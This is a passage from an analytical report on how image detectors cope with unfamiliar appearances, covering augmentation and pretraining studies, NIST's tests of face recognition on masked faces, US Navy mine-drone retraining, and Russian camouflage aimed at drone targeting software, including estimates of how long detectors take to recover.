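Each c is a chain of one to three random operations, such as rotating the image or reducing its number of colours. The weights w are random and add up to 1, and m is a random number between 0 and 1. Long chains of operations can ruin an image, so blending the results with the original helps to keep the object recognisable. The program makes two such versions of every image and minimises

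L(p, y) + λ × JS(p, p₁, p₂)

where p, p₁ and p₂ are the network's class probabilities for the original and the two versions. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if all three agree and grows as they differ. The second term therefore penalises a network for changing its answer when only the surface of the image has changed.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested four networks on tiny photographs with 15 distortions they had kept out of training, and the average error fell from 29.0% to 12.5%. These networks were classifiers. With a detector, rotating or shifting a training image also moves the object out of its box, so the developer has to adjust the boxes or use only colour changes.

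Such gains depend partly on the choice of test. Mintun and colleagues created 30 candidates for their dissimilar distortions and picked ten that were about as hard for an ordinary network as the usual 15. The table gives percentage error rates on ImageNet.

| Training | Usual distortions | Dissimilar distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| With restyled images | 52.4 | 55.8 |
| With AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
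| With patches of noise | 49.3 | 56.6 |

AugMix and patches of noise did equally well on the usual test. On the dissimilar distortions, AugMix kept 60% of its gain, restyled images kept a third, and patches of noise kept an eighth. More varied training changes generally kept more of their gain.

According to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), changing the training images remains a dominant way to handle distorted pictures, alongside newer methods that fine-tune selected parts of a network.

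### From k patterns to the next one

The 512 combinations that Mintun and colleagues compared were all the possible subsets of nine basic image changes, so the number of changes in training ranged from zero to nine. What predicted the error was how close the nearest training change came to the test distortion:

d = min over a of ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖

The distance between a test distortion and the closest change used in training can be measured by comparing the average shifts they cause in a network's features. Adding a change to the training set can never increase this distance, and it reduces the distance only if the new change is closer to the test distortion than all the earlier ones. Adding many dissimilar changes raised the error much less than adding a few similar ones lowered it, so a developer can include changes that may turn out to be useless at little risk.

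If the same holds for paint, training a detector on five very different patterns, such as stripes, spots, leaves, splinters and large blocks, should prepare it better for an unfamiliar pattern than training it on fifty kinds of stripes. However, how different two patterns look to people may not match how different they are for the detector, as with the two similar-looking kinds of noise in the 2018 distortion experiment.

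None of these experiments measured T(k) for painted vehicles. Tobin and colleagues located small objects on a table, Tremblay and colleagues tested ordinary cars, and Mintun and colleagues varied their combinations on tiny photographs. A developer with a simulator could measure it by rendering the same trucks in 20 patterns, training on 1, 2, 5 and 10 of the patterns, and testing on the rest. The developer would still need a few real painted trucks to check that the result carries over from simulation.

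### Very broad pretraining

A developer can also start from a model already trained on hundreds of millions of web images. CLIP, which was trained on images with captions, does far better than older networks on tests such as ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings of ImageNet's classes. Researchers disagree about whether this is because CLIP learned features that carry over to new styles or simply because it was trained on many drawings.

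In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested the second explanation by removing lookalikes from CLIP's training data. They deleted the 8.3 million images, out of about 201 million, that resembled a test sketch more closely than any image in ImageNet's training set did, then retrained CLIP from scratch. Its accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to reach about 14%. The researchers concluded that close lookalikes could not explain most of CLIP's advantage.

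Several of the same researchers challenged that conclusion a year later. The reduced training set still contained at least 11 million drawings, paintings and other artistic images, and a sketch of a cat may help a model recognise a sketch of a dog. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore set out to exclude all artistic images. They labelled thousands of images by hand, trained a classifier to separate photographs from artistic images, and used it to collect 57 million photographs. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of CLIP models trained on equally large sets and tested on images that the researchers also sorted by style.

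| Training images | Photographs | Artistic images |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by artistic images | 39.0 | 40.8 |

Models trained without artistic images were less than half as accurate on them as models trained with them. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so adding more photographs did not close the gap. The researchers expect the same result with larger collections, but they did not have enough sorted images to test this. For this change of style, their experiment is the stronger of the two because it removed artistic images from training, not just the closest matches.

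With LAION-C, Li and colleagues changed the test images instead of the training data. To check that their six distortions were rare on the web, they used CLIP's features to measure the distance between the distorted images and a collection of web images. The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for an older test with blur and noise. They then tested 58 vision models, two general-purpose models and 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds and chose among 16 categories.

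| Model or person | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| EVA-G, the best model | 67.5 |
| ViT-H, pretrained on web images | 57.3 |
| Best person | 55.2 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 |
| Average person | 47.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 19.9 |

Large models can cope with some changes they are unlikely to have seen. But the models differ in size and design as well as in training data, so the gap between EVA-G and ResNet-50 can't be attributed to broad pretraining alone. ViT-B, a smaller model pretrained on web images, scored only 36.4%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to the general-purpose models of late 2026.

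Matching people on this test also doesn't require much robustness. ViT-H did so even though the distortions lowered its accuracy by more than 40 points. Some of the remaining accuracy probably came from the background. At the strongest setting, stickers covered about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models used the background that was still visible. Background can help a model identify a fish, but it is less help in detecting a truck, because a road looks much the same with or without one.

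The results are compatible, because broad pretraining helps most with appearances that are in the training images. A developer may not care whether a model generalises well to zebra stripes or has simply seen many striped things, since images of them are common on the web. The distinction matters more for a covering that few people have photographed.

Broad pretraining may also reduce how much new data later retraining needs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained on more photographs needed far fewer artistic images to reach a given accuracy on such images.

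Detectors tested in 2026 gave similarly mixed results. Yu and colleagues' open-vocabulary detector reached most of its final score on clip art from a written prompt alone, before any fine-tuning. Stein and colleagues' detector also started with broad pretraining, but after it was fine-tuned on plain vehicles, camouflage sharply lowered its score. Fine-tuning on such a narrow set may have weakened some of its earlier robustness, much as training on ordinary photographs undid the effect of training on restyled ones.

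### Sensors and features that paint leaves unchanged

Instead of preparing a camera's detector for every kind of paint, a developer can add information that paint hardly affects.

| Information | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, from a thermal camera | A second camera, usually with lower resolution, and new training images | Vehicles as cool as their surroundings; covers that hide heat |
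| Depth, from LiDAR | A laser scanner, with its weight and power use | Distant objects; nets and branches |
| Motion, from radar or video | Tracking over time | Parked vehicles; hostile ones that move normally |
| Shape, from the ordinary camera | Training with varied surfaces | Very small objects; covers that break up the outline |

A thermal camera records the heat a surface gives off, so a warm engine remains visible under new paint. Painted stripes may still be partly visible in the thermal image, because black paint heats up more than white paint in sunlight. A thermal detector also has its own training distribution, and Venkat and Anjali's detector did much worse on recordings they had kept out of training.

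Depth helps mainly at short range. In the street scenes of Cao and colleagues, a system that accepted every object found by either the camera or LiDAR would miss only about 5% of objects within 10 metres, but 59% of those beyond 50 metres. It would also accept the false alarms of both sensors.

Using shape from the ordinary camera needs no new hardware, but shape is hard to separate from paint. Reducing the picture to its edges would remove colour, but it would keep the edges of every stripe along with the outline. Geirhos and colleagues found that ordinary networks did much worse than people on silhouettes, and worse still on edge drawings. A developer who wants a network to rely on shape therefore has to train it to do so, for example with random textures.

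Motion can expose an object even when its appearance is a perfect disguise. Reifschneider tested this for boats that a shore camera had labelled as harmless. One check flags a boat that moves unusually fast for its apparent type. Another uses its closing rate, the speed at which it gets nearer to the site under protection:

closing rate = speed × cos(angle between its course and the direct line to the site)

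In simulated direct attacks at 15 to 20 knots by boats that looked recreational, the closing-rate check flagged 94% to 95% of the boats, while the speed check flagged only 12%. Many recreational boats probably travel that fast, but few head straight for a port installation at that speed. A boat approaching at an angle has a lower closing rate, but the speed check can catch it if it is going fast enough.

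Using both checks falsely flagged 4.9% of harmless boats overall and 12.3% of recreational ones. Reifschneider added simulated attacks to recorded tracks of real boats and used transponder data instead of radar, so these rates may differ at a real port. An attacker can also avoid both checks by moving slowly. From six nautical miles away, a boat staying below the closing-rate limit would take at least 31 minutes to arrive, which gives the defenders more time to notice it by other means. But a boat that turns towards the site late can reduce the warning to about a minute.

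Trucks are harder to tell apart by their motion because they all move alike on roads. Motion could reveal a vehicle that the detector has missed, but it would rarely show whether the vehicle is military.

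## How long recovery has taken in practice

A detector whose training did not prepare it for a new look keeps failing on it until a retrained version is in service. Before then, people have to notice the failure, collect and label images of the new look, retrain and test the detector, and distribute it to every machine that runs it. Laboratory experiments mainly cover labelling and training. They start with images already collected and end with a test score, so they give little idea of how many weeks or months a real recovery takes.

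The evidence from real cases is patchy. The best measurements come from face recognition in 2020, when people in many countries suddenly began to wear masks. US Navy officials have said how quickly they can now update underwater drones' software, but not how much better the updated software is at finding mines. For Russia's striped trucks, the only evidence is specialists' opinions and a brief Ukrainian statement.

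### Face masks

Face recognition software is often used to check whether two photographs show the same person, as when a smartphone unlocks for its owner. The software finds the face in each photograph, reduces it to a list of numbers called a template, and calculates how similar the two templates are. If the similarity is above a threshold, it reports a match. Rejecting the right person is called a false non-match, which corresponds to a detector's miss, and accepting a stranger is called a false match.

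Developers had built most face recognition software for uncovered faces, so widespread mask-wearing presented it with an unfamiliar appearance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was already running a continuous test of algorithms that developers submitted, so it could compare software from before and after masks became common. In July 2020 it published results for algorithms it had received before mid-March. In November, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) added 65 newer algorithms in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, for a total of 152.

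Both rounds used the same 6.2 million photographs. The stored photographs came from applications for immigration benefits and showed uncovered faces. The new ones came from US border crossings, and NIST used software to draw masks on them. The test resembles a border check in which a masked traveller is compared with an old visa photograph. The table gives the share of people the software wrongly rejected at a threshold that accepted no more than 1 in 100,000 strangers.

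| Algorithms | Without mask (%) | With mask (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The most accurate | 0.3–0.5 | 2.4–5 |
| Some others that did well without masks | under 1 | 10–40 |

The best algorithms would wrongly reject 300 to 500 of every 100,000 unmasked travellers and 2,400 to 5,000 of every 100,000 masked ones. Every algorithm submitted after mid-March still made more errors on masked faces than on uncovered ones. Ngan and colleagues liken the best results on masked faces to the state of the art on uncovered faces in mid-2017, so masks set the leading software back by about three years.

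In the best cases, developers' newer algorithms wrongly rejected a tenth as many masked people as their older ones. But the median error rate of the newer algorithms was only about 25% lower than that of the older ones.

All this happened in less than nine months, between mid-March and the end of November. That is an upper limit on how long the successful developers took, because NIST recorded when they submitted their algorithms, not when they began work or had a usable version. NIST also planned further rounds, so the November results show only what developers had achieved by late 2020.

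### Why masks still caused errors

The largest masks in the test hid about 70% of the face, and retraining can't recover the shape of a nose the camera doesn't see. If missing information causes the errors, they should increase as the mask covers more of the face. NIST tested this by moving the top edge of the mask. The table shows how many times higher the error rate was with a mask than without one, for the median of the newer algorithms.

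| Top edge of the mask | Error rate, relative to no mask |
|---|---|
| Below the nose | about 6 times |
| Partway up the nose, as people usually wear it | about 20 times |
| Near the eyes | about 30 times |

Wide masks that stretch across the cheeks also caused about 1.5 times as many false rejections as round ones.

Many algorithms made more errors with red and black masks than with white and light-blue ones. Masks of the same shape hide the same part of the face whatever their colour, so missing information cannot explain this difference. NIST did not investigate the reason. The software may have learned from photographs with few large red or black patches in the middle of a face. If so, more varied training images could remove that part of the error.

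The differences between algorithms also suggest that, for most developers, the hidden part of the face was not yet the main limit on accuracy in November 2020. All the algorithms received the same photographs, so one that rejected 40% of masked people had as much information as one that rejected 5%. The hidden part may have been the main limit for the best few developers, but even they could have had room to improve.

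The errors can also be harder to work around than ordinary ones. A traveller rejected by the software can normally try again with a different expression or a better angle, but Ngan and colleagues warn that a second attempt may not help if the algorithm consistently fails on masked faces. Similarly, a drone might still fail to recognise a striped truck after filming it for another ten seconds.

### What the mask test can't show

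NIST did not train any of the algorithms or look inside them, and it did not know which ones their developers had designed with masks in mind. Developers may have retrained existing software on masked faces, but they may also have changed its design. Ngan and colleagues describe one possible design, which first checks whether a face is masked. If it is, the software compares only the area around the eyes. Otherwise, it compares the whole face. A developer could build much of this without retraining on masked faces by using an existing network for the area around the eyes.

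Ordinary progress may also account for some of the improvement, since developers were trying to improve their software's recognition of uncovered faces too. The 25% difference between the medians also partly reflects who took part, because submission was voluntary and the developers who sent algorithms before March were not necessarily the same as those who sent them afterwards. The tenfold improvements are more informative because they compare the same developer's older and newer software. But isolating the effect of retraining would require training two copies of one algorithm, with masked faces in the training images of only one, and testing both.

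A few algorithms from before the pandemic were still among the most accurate on masked faces in November, which suggests that good preparation can sometimes make a quick repair unnecessary.

The drawn masks were simpler than real ones, because the software fitted each mask to the face and filled it with a single colour, without folds or printed patterns. They also did not reproduce the way a real dark mask can make a camera brighten the whole picture and overexpose the skin around the eyes. In NIST's *Face Recognition Software Shows Improvement in Recognizing Masked Faces*, Ngan advises owners of these systems to test their own algorithm on photographs of people in actual masks.

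### When both photographs show a mask

NIST also tested pairs of photos in which both faces were masked, as might happen if an airport photographs a masked traveller at check-in and again at the gate. With the threshold unchanged, many algorithms wrongly rejected fewer pairs showing the same person than when only one face was masked. An engineer who looked only at these rejections would conclude that the software was performing better.

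But most algorithms also accepted 10 to 100 times as many strangers, so a threshold that normally lets through 1 stranger in 100,000 would then let through between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. This is probably because masks make two faces look more alike, which raises the similarity score whether or not they belong to the same person. Raising the threshold would keep out more strangers but also reject more of the right people.

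Algorithms from two developers, Idemia and Pensees, had nearly constant false match rates whether neither, one or both faces were masked. So the problem was avoidable, at least with drawn masks. A retrained truck detector needs to be checked on other striped objects for the same reason.

### The US Navy's underwater drones

The US Navy uses underwater drones to search the seabed for mines. The drones' software marks suspicious shapes in images made mainly with sonar, which uses echoes instead of light, and sailors review the results. The software can fail on a new type of mine or on a familiar type in a new place. Nick Ksiazek, the Marine Corps major who led the project, told Bloomberg in 2024 that recognising objects on sand is different from recognising them among rocks or debris.

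In 2022, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military, hired five companies to speed up updates to this software. The programme is called Project AMMO. The companies' tools track how well the models work in the field, help developers retrain them and send the new versions to the drones. Other contractors, such as Northrop Grumman and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, develop the models.

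The Navy tried the whole process in a military exercise in autumn 2023. Commander Eli Ford said in a statement quoted by ExecutiveBiz that participants collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and returned them to the operators. The Defense Innovation Unit reported that the tools had cut update time by 97%. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that an update went from taking six months to taking a few days. This is consistent with the 97% figure, since 3% of six months is about five and a half days.

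At least part of the time saved came from delivering new models faster rather than training them faster. Ksiazek explained that the Navy used to take the drones out of the ocean to install a new model, but can now send one remotely when a drone surfaces.

The companies' own figures are less consistent. Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino* gives six days for retraining and another six for deployment, while a summary of the same case study on another website gives two weeks for each. In *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options*, Stone (2026) quotes an estimate by Thomas Robinson, Domino's chief operating officer, for moving drones from the Baltic Sea to the Strait of Hormuz.

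| Who gives the figure | What it covers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Innovation Unit | Updating models in the 2023 exercise | 6 months | A few days |
| Ksiazek | Deploying models | 6 months | Under a week |
| Domino Data Lab | Deploying models | 6 months | 6 days |
| Domino Data Lab | Retraining models | 12 months | 6 days |
| Summary of Domino's case study | Deploying models | 6 months | 2 weeks |
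| Summary of Domino's case study | Retraining models | 12 months | 2 weeks |
| Robinson | Preparing for Iranian instead of Russian mines | A year | A week |

The officials' figures are the safest to use because they come from the customer and refer to an exercise that took place, while Robinson's is a prediction about a possible move. The Navy still seems satisfied with the tools, since in April 2026, while it was clearing Iranian mines from the strait, it awarded Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million to expand the company's role.

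These figures measure how soon a new model reaches a drone, not how many new mines the old model missed or how many the new one still misses. A team could cut its update time by 97% and deliver a model no more accurate than the last. Officials told Bloomberg that searches of the ocean floor now take half as long and that missions need ten fewer sailors, but these gains come from having software do work that sailors used to do by eye, and they don't show how much each round of retraining adds.

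The Navy also had advantages that an engineer whose system fails to recognise a striped truck may lack. Its drones come back with their recordings, and sailors review images as part of their normal work, so they can notice and label a new kind of mine without extra work. The organisers of an exercise also know in advance that new data will arrive. An attack drone does not come back, so its pictures help the engineers only if it transmits them before impact. Six days is therefore a reasonable figure for a well-organised update but optimistic for recovery from a surprise.

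### Tyres on Russian bombers

In August 2023, satellite pictures showed car tyres on the wings and body of a Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2, a Russian air base about 300 miles from Ukraine. Ukrainian drones had attacked the base many times. Some observers thought the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from explosions, and others thought they were meant to confuse weapons that recognise targets from images.

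In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, supported the second explanation, saying that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* presents her remark as confirmation of the Russian motive. But Moore gave no error rates, and Michael Foster, the command's chief data officer, had earlier described the purpose only as "presumed".

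The repair might not have involved retraining. Ukraine had missiles that compare infrared camera images with a stored library of targets. If they match the images directly against stored pictures, an engineer might only have to add a picture of a bomber with tyres, whereas a trained detector needs enough examples to adjust its parameters without losing its other abilities.

Moore was mainly concerned about speed. She argued that if the software takes six months to learn about tyres, the other side can put something else on the wings the next day, and the work has gained very little. In DefenseScoop's *Why Centcom wants ‘self-service’ computer vision for warfighters*, she and Foster described a programme to let military analysts label images and build their own models in seven days or less. Centcom was still inviting proposals to meet that goal in 2024, and nobody had achieved it.

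Even seven days may be too long for some changes. Moore gave the example of an opponent who changes cars every day, so that a model good at finding a red Toyota has to find a white van instead. A model retrained once a week would always be out of date, and a detector that already recognises vehicles of many types and colours would be more useful.

### Striped trucks

Russian bloggers began to report trucks with dazzle camouflage in late May 2026, according to *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a France 24 article republished by Modern Ghana. The term originally meant the bold shapes that Britain's navy painted on ships in the First World War, which made it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed. The camouflage on the trucks is presumably aimed at software.

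The paint came in more than one design from the start. In *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, published on 1 June, Newdick (2026) described two patterns, one with roughly straight stripes and one with leaf-like swirls. Both covered most of the truck, including the wheels. If engineers had retrained a system using only pictures of the straight stripes, it might still have failed to recognise trucks with the swirls.

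Humphreys estimated that retraining would require thousands of images but did not say how many days it would take. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian government-backed platform for defence technology, told RFE/RL that the Russians keep testing new camouflage and the Ukrainians keep adapting, but declined to give specifics.

RFE/RL, Newdick and France 24 give no miss rate for striped trucks before or after retraining, so they don't establish that the paint ever worked, let alone how quickly Ukraine recovered. France 24 quotes one Russian blogger who doubted that the paint would affect modern algorithms at all and thought that only combat experience would show whether it did.

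One reason for doubt is that people are still involved. Brave1 says a human authorises every strike, and the Radionavigation Laboratory noted in July 2026 that remote operators still fly the drones on the battlefield. People can spot a striped truck far more easily than a dark green one. Newdick concludes that the paint is useful mainly while a drone is searching by itself where no Ukrainian is likely to be watching.

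The paint can still protect a truck when a human must approve the strike. The Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine uses, can let an operator choose from objects that its software may already have flagged, and one operator could supervise several drones. The operator can stop a drone from hitting the wrong thing, but may never look at a truck that the software hasn't flagged, and so may never approve a strike on it.

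Thermal cameras are another reason for doubt. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian organisation Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that the paint would offer very little protection if a drone relies mainly on heat. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, said the result depends on how a drone combines its cameras and on whether the paint itself reduces the heat the truck gives off.

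After retraining, a striped truck might be in more danger than if its crew had not added the stripes. Newdick points out that nothing else on the battlefield looks like these trucks, so engineers could train a detector to look for the pattern. A pattern that only one army uses is stronger evidence that a truck is military than plain green paint is.

A detector that relies on stripes would also endanger civilians. Marijan warns that training too heavily on one pattern could make the software flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or a design on a building. According to RFE/RL, military and civilian vehicles share the roads where these drones search for targets.

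Marijan also thinks the paint may be worthwhile even if it isn't very effective. It costs little, and every new design forces the other side to spend time adapting.

### Racing the next coat of paint

A simple calculation shows why the time matters so much. Suppose that the trucks get a new pattern every T days, that the retrained detector is in service R days after each pattern first appears, and that the paint works perfectly until then and not at all afterwards. The share of the time during which the paint works is

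R / T, or 100% if R is greater than T

If the pattern changes every 30 days and recovery takes 6 days, the paint works 20% of the time. If recovery takes 180 days, the paint always works, because by the time the detector is updated for the first pattern, the trucks are already painted with the seventh.

| Recovery time | New paint every 7 days | Every 30 days | Every 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 86% | 20% | 7% |
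| 30 days | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| 180 days | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Cutting recovery from 180 days to 30 is valuable against an opponent who repaints every three months, but makes no difference against one who repaints at least every 30 days. A faster update is therefore worthwhile only if it is ready before the opponent repaints again, and the engineers may not know when that will be.

The calculation assumes that crews repaint the whole fleet in a day, which is unrealistic for a large fleet. If they instead repaint an equal number of trucks each day over the full 30 days, and recovery takes 6 days, only a fifth of the trucks have the new pattern when the update arrives. Averaged over the month, the paint then protects 2% of the trucks instead of 20%. Few painted trucks are on the roads in the first days, though, so the engineers may need longer than 6 days to collect enough pictures.

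It also assumes that crews can always come up with new patterns. Suppose they have only six, use each for 30 days and then repeat them in the same order. If the engineers begin work on each pattern as soon as it appears and keep all the earlier ones in the training images, the update for the first pattern is ready on day 180, when that pattern returns. The updates for the other five are also ready when those patterns return, so the paint stops working after six months even though each update takes that long.

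Real retraining also leaves some error. Suppose a detector normally misses 10% of trucks, but misses 40% of those with new paint and still misses 15% of them after retraining. With a recovery time of 6 days and new paint every 30, the average miss rate is

0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 15% = 20%

With a recovery time of 180 days, the average miss rate is 40%. But if the stripes become a useful cue, so that the retrained detector misses only 5% of striped trucks, the average with a 6-day recovery falls to 12%, slightly more than the 10% for plain trucks. If recovery then took less than about four days, painted trucks would on average be easier to find than plain ones.

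### Where the days go

To shorten recovery, the engineers first need to know which of the six steps takes longest. The times below are invented, but each delay is realistic.

| Step | Days | Possible cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 10 | A missed truck leaves no box to check |
| Collecting | 5 | Few painted trucks pass a camera |
| Labelling | 1 | Crowded scenes need many boxes |
| Training | 1 | Several runs are necessary to choose the mixture |
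| Testing | 2 | The test needs trucks that are not in the training images |
| Distributing | 1 | Some drones have no connection |

The total is 20 days, so paint that changes every 30 days works 67% of the time. Halving both labelling and training time saves one day and lowers this only to 63%. Noticing the paint after 2 days instead of 10 lowers it to 40%. In this example, the engineers would gain more from having someone regularly look through images without any boxes than from buying faster computers.

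Skipping the tests would save two days, but the new detector could go into service when it no longer detects other vehicles or mistakes striped awnings for vehicles. A safer way to save time is to prepare most of the test material before any new paint appears. The old test set, the collection of striped objects and the rules for accepting a new detector do not depend on the next pattern, so the engineers only have to wait for pictures of the newly painted trucks.

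Collection time depends on how many examples the detector needs. If drones photographed ten different newly painted trucks each day, collecting fifty would take five days. Fifty may be enough for a strong general detector, since a few dozen varied examples sometimes brought most of the gain in laboratory tests. Collecting three thousand different trucks would take 300 days, and crews who repaint every month would have changed the pattern ten times by then. If a detector needs thousands of images, the engineers will have to take many frames of each truck or add the paint to old photographs with an image editor.
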